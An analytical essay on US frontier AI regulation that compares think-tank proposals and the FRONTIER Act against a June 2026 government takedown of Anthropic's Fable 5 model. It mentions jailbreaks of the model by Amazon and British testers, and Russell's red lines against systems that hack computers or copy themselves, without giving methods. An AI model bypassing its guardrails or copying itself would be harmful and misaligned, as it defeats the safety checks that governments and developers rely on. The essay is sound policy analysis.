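Congress is slow, and so are the agencies that carry out its laws. The main bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give officials 180 days to write its first regulations. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within 153 days. *Radical Optionality* adds that current AI systems write code for the next generation, and that institutions tend to notice exponential growth too late, as some epidemiologists did with COVID-19 in early 2020. This difference in speed is a good reason to build expertise in government early, but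 a weaker reason to decide case by case, because officials without that expertise improvise badly.

The government also has to keep some evidence secret, such as a working jailbreak or how it learned that a foreign intelligence service wanted a model. But judges and congressional committees regularly handle classified material, so secrecy doesn't justify skipping a hearing that could be held in private.

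Developers can also game a fixed threshold. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a lab could stop just short of that number or learn to get the same abilities from less computing. The bill closes one loophole by counting later fine-tuning toward the total. However, it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside even the bill's emergency powers. Published tests have a similar weakness, because a developer can tune its filters to the questions it expects.

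Companies can exploit discretion too. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticizes a system in which outcomes depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to notice and miss what developers hide. A lab that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell an administration that behaves this way. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly argues that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if it can trigger enforcement. This may be the most serious drawback of discretion, because officials who lose the labs' confidence will lack the evidence they need to make good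 decisions.

No statute can remove the need for judgment about whether a model is safe to release. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, notes that tests of a model's hacking abilities will rarely be straightforward, and asks who would make the final decision. Congress can name that person and require written reasons, but it can't decide in advance what every test result means.

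### How specific R Street has been

In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer call for clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control, but they do not define the standards, the burden of proof or the appeal process. Other work by R Street's scholars narrows the possibilities, mostly by ruling out options.

In a September article for the R Street Institute, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman criticize the Sanders-Casar bill, which would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause AI development indefinitely, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. They call its provisions some of the most radical ever proposed in American legislation. They also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself, since he has proposed funding public programs from AI companies' returns while trying to restrict the development that would produce those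 returns. Based on the article, R Street is very unlikely to accept a powerful new AI department, but it is harder to infer what it would think of a much narrower power to suspend one model.

R Street's most concrete ideas for limiting a national security power concern internet routers. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thielman criticizes the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which blocked sales of new foreign-made consumer routers unless they received a "conditional approval". He supports a pending bill that would require the FCC to explain its specific security concern to Congress before adding equipment to its list. The FCC could list only entities that foreign adversaries control, and Congress would review any listing of a whole class of products.

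Thielman doesn't apply these limits to AI models, but they would have changed the June 12 order considerably. Lutnick would have had to tell Congress what he feared before he sent the letter. If he could restrict only customers under an adversary's control, Anthropic's British engineers and Canadian customers would have kept their access. But a criminal in London who wasn't controlled by an adversary would have kept access too, so rules written for foreign equipment don't fit every danger from a domestic AI model.

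Thierer, who believes in permissionless innovation, and Dalton, who complains that the government never had to show actual harm, would both put the burden of proof on the government. But requiring that proof would mean waiting until somebody had used a jailbreak to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital, and it isn't clear that Dalton wants that. Chilson and Thierer's call for the "rule of law" suggests some kind of appeal to a court, though they don't describe one.

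R Street's position is clearest on state laws. In November 2026, more than a year after asking Congress for a national framework, Thierer was still complaining about a growing patchwork of state rules. He expected states to pass more laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, along with new mandates for robots. He thought the costs would fall heavily on smaller companies that build applications.

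### Licensing before release

People use "FDA for AI" to describe quite different systems. Discussing approval regulation for frontier AI, Carpenter (2024) asked whether the phrase meant any agency, any screening process or something more demanding. He allowed that critics such as Thierer and Chilson might be right, but thought people should first work out what such a system would contain.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, is one of the best-known supporters of licensing before release. He compares powerful AI to nuclear power stations and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public is exposed to them. He wants regulators to set "red lines", such as a ban on systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and to require developers to prove that their systems won't cross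 them. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he also called for regulators to recall systems that broke the rules.

Russell's argument is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. A developer knows its model better than any official and profits from releasing it, so it seems fair to make the developer pay to prove the model is safe. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a model will resist every jailbreak, so a strict regulator might approve no frontier models. Russell would probably accept that result for a dangerous system, while Thierer and Chilson would see it as confirming what they have written about the FDA.

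Licensing might not have prevented the June takedown either. An ordinary licensing agency might well have approved Fable 5, since officials who knew about the launch let it go ahead. Amazon would then have reported its jailbreak two days later, and the agency would have had to decide whether to suspend the license, on what evidence and with how much warning. Officials handled those questions badly on June 12. A much stricter agency could have avoided them by rejecting Fable 5 because British government testers had developed a jailbreak for it within hours.

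### Three proposals from July

John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is closest to R Street in temperament. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) calls the events of June "vibe policymaking". He would score each danger by severity, as security researchers already score software flaws, and decide in advance how to respond to each score. Independent auditors would check models, and monitoring would continue after release. The government would see models early but would not control their release.

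Bailey asks "who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse", but leaves the answers to others. His scoring system would start from a draft by Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which gives the biggest companies a lot of influence over how officials measure them. He also wants to connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, directly to the national security agencies. That may be sensible, since those agencies have the relevant expertise, but Chilson and Thierer want to keep them from taking over.

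The most detailed plan comes from Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and national security. He would turn the center into an independent agency with fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding. It would review each frontier model for up to 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to give the company a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. The government would bear the burden of proof, and courts could review the result.

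Rasser matches the remedy to the problem:

1. A narrow jailbreak calls for a patch and monitoring.
2. If a model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer may have to limit access and keep better logs.
3. A highly dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass calls for temporary restrictions and required fixes.
4. An acute threat to national security leads to an emergency order and a classified review.

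By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak belonged on the first step, but if the National Security Agency was right that someone could remove the guardrails, the jailbreak belonged on the third or fourth. No one can settle that disagreement from the list, but Rasser's plan would have made someone responsible for settling it.

Skeptics doubt that testers can review a frontier model in 72 hours. Rasser replies that they would check one specific claim against results they already had from the earlier review. A larger problem is that Fable 5 would presumably have stayed online during those 72 hours, and on June 12 officials weren't willing to wait even until the end of the evening. The plan would also take money. Rasser says the center has about 30 staff and $30 million in total funding since 2024, and points to proposals for $100 million a year.

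He defends the pre-release review as a "known, priceable cost" that would run alongside the labs' own testing. Chilson and Thierer partly conceded this when they ranked the June 12 order below an FDA, but they would still reject a mandatory review. Their worry has some force, because if Anthropic's testing and the government's did not overlap, 30 days would be a large share of the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

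Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would start smaller, with voluntary reviews at the center, more technical staff and better tests, and have legislation follow. They thought a major AI law was unlikely in 2026, and that neither the government nor private testers were ready to examine models at scale. Under a voluntary system the developer keeps the final decision, so it has nothing to appeal. Rasser thinks the voluntary approach failed, because the administration issued the June 12 order only ten days after announcing a voluntary review. But the review had not started by then, so it's hard to say that it failed.

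Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry more about what comes after Mythos, which they think was fairly easy to handle because companies could patch their software quickly. If a model helped people design a biological weapon, defenders would need vaccines and stockpiles of equipment, which take much longer to prepare. Published weights can't be recalled either. The case for examining a model before release grows stronger as the release becomes harder to reverse, and any emergency order may come too late.

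Two other proposals would change less. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) recommends written notice, a chance to fix the problem, deadlines and an appeal. Under these rules, officials in June would have told Anthropic about the jailbreak in confidence and given it a deadline to patch the flaw, as security researchers do with software companies. The Atlantic Council would let the Commerce Department's export control bureau restrict a model only after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation made a written finding. Kessler and Anthropic have each cited the center's work in their own defense, and a written finding in June would have shown what the center concluded.

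| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Before or after release | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russell's licensing | A regulator | The developer's proof of safety | Before, with recalls after | Not central to his case; presumably the courts |
| Bailey | Left open | Severity scores and independent audits | Government access before, monitoring after | He asks for recourse but doesn't design it |
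| Rasser | An independent agency | Findings that outside experts have validated | Both | The courts |
| Leicht and Phillips-Robins | The developer, for now | Voluntary government tests | Mostly before | None needed while reviews are voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the commerce secretary intervenes | Audits, and a written finding for a final order | Mostly after | A department hearing, then a federal court |

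### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act combines a limited emergency power with standing rules that become stricter as a developer grows. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

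Safeguards count as adequate if the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that exceeds the casualty and damage thresholds in Anthropic's October draft. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the decision to license evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. That reasonably answers the complaint that statutes age quickly, but a developer reading the act would not know which jailbreaks are serious enough to matter until the regulations were issued.

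Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group, objects that the bill would still let developers weigh the costs and benefits themselves and decide whether to release a dangerous model. The group does credit the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. Thierer and Chilson might see leaving the release decision to developers as the bill's main virtue, because developers would not need a license to launch.

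The emergency power belongs to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model, or restrict particular uses or groups of users, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" and explaining the finding in writing. This final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The secretary could act sooner by issuing a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and expire within 45 days.

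Under the bill, every order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball compared the June 12 order to a drug ban after which nobody knew whether officials wanted a cure for one side effect, a cure for all side effects, or an apology. The bill would require officials to specify which safety condition had to be met, which would probably rule out demanding an apology.

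### June 12 under R Street's principles and under the bill

The June 12 order met one of R Street's three requirements, civilian control. If the other two had been in force, Anthropic would have known beforehand which failures could get Fable 5 taken down, and the public would have learned how officials reached their decision. But R Street's principles don't determine whether Fable 5 would have stayed online, because that depends on where Congress set the threshold.

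The FRONTIER Act is specific enough for a more detailed test. Suppose that it had been law, and that Lutnick had responded to Amazon's warning with a provisional order on June 12:

- Before issuing it, he would have had to give Anthropic notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the flaw, or else explain in writing why the danger left no time.
- By June 15, Congress would have received the order and his preliminary reasons.
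- Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request an expedited hearing. It would have seen all the information on which Lutnick relied, and he would have had to show that adequate evidence supported the order.
- If Anthropic had asked him on June 12 to rescind the order, he would have owed it a written answer by June 26.
- Without a final order, the restrictions would have ended by July 27 at the latest.

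Lutnick could also have addressed the actual problem by restricting Fable 5's cybersecurity functions for everybody, or by requiring a stronger filter, without asking anyone's nationality. Anthropic's foreign staff could then have continued working on the repair.

The facts might not have met the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which for cyber weapons covers only help "that is not publicly available". Anthropic would have argued that other public models offered the same help. The government could have replied that the bill's separate exclusion for public information covers only information that people can find in a source other than an AI model. That wording suggests that Congress didn't want a dangerous model to be exempt just because a similar one was already public. Anthropic would still have had the better case on the published evidence, because finding a few known flaws falls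 far short of causing $1 billion in damage. A broader finding by the National Security Agency could have changed the result.

In some respects, the bill would have given Anthropic limited protection. It sets no minimum notice period, so officials could have argued that the Friday phone calls were enough. Lutnick could have chosen the hearing officer for a challenge to his own order. Unless he followed the provisional order with a final one, courts could have reviewed it only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. He would not have had to publish the provisional order, so the public might have known little more than it did in June. The actual controls ended after 18 days, well before the bill's 45-day limit, so Anthropic would mainly have gained written reasons and a known way out of the controls, rather than an earlier end to them.

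The bill would also bar any official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under this section, and it would let companies sue over any attempt. But Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a later secretary could give the same reason to claim that the limit didn't apply. Anthropic could reply that the real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack, and a court would then have to decide what had motivated the department. Congress could avoid that dispute by stating whether the limit covers export controls on the use of a model over the internet.

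The office that would implement the FRONTIER Act may be weak, a criticism *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes in its title. The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint and could overrule on emergency orders. The sponsors' outline, *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), mentions no funding for the office. Rasser's independent agency would put more distance between the evidence and the politician who acts on it.

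### Where legislation stood in December 2026

Congress had passed no statute on frontier model safety by early December. Before the takedown, Obernolte and Trahan had a broader draft ready, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the FRONTIER Act as part of that effort. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with three members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day, and it was still in committee in September.

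The FRONTIER Act would block state rules on how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks, a ban aimed at the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the ban would never expire. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws on consumer protection and civil rights. Much of the growth in state AI laws that Thierer predicted in November, such as laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, could therefore continue. The bill comes fairly close to what he and Chilson asked for after the takedown, but it would do much less to end the patchwork of state laws, which he has opposed for longer.

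*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. He also hoped to add language on containing models, after the security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. On September 16, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

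Ted Lieu, who signed the letter questioning Lutnick about the June 12 order, sponsored a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who also signed the letter, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. So three of the four members who challenged the takedown want the government to be able to shut down a model, as long as Congress defines that power. If both bills passed, Congress would have to reconcile the department's shutdown power with the FRONTIER Act's rule that only the commerce secretary may act.

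Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer published the outline of another bipartisan safety bill, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

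The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Thierer thought the new majority would prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House, and would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. He may be right, though Trahan's party will control the committees and her bill already has Republican sponsors. Unpassed bills expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
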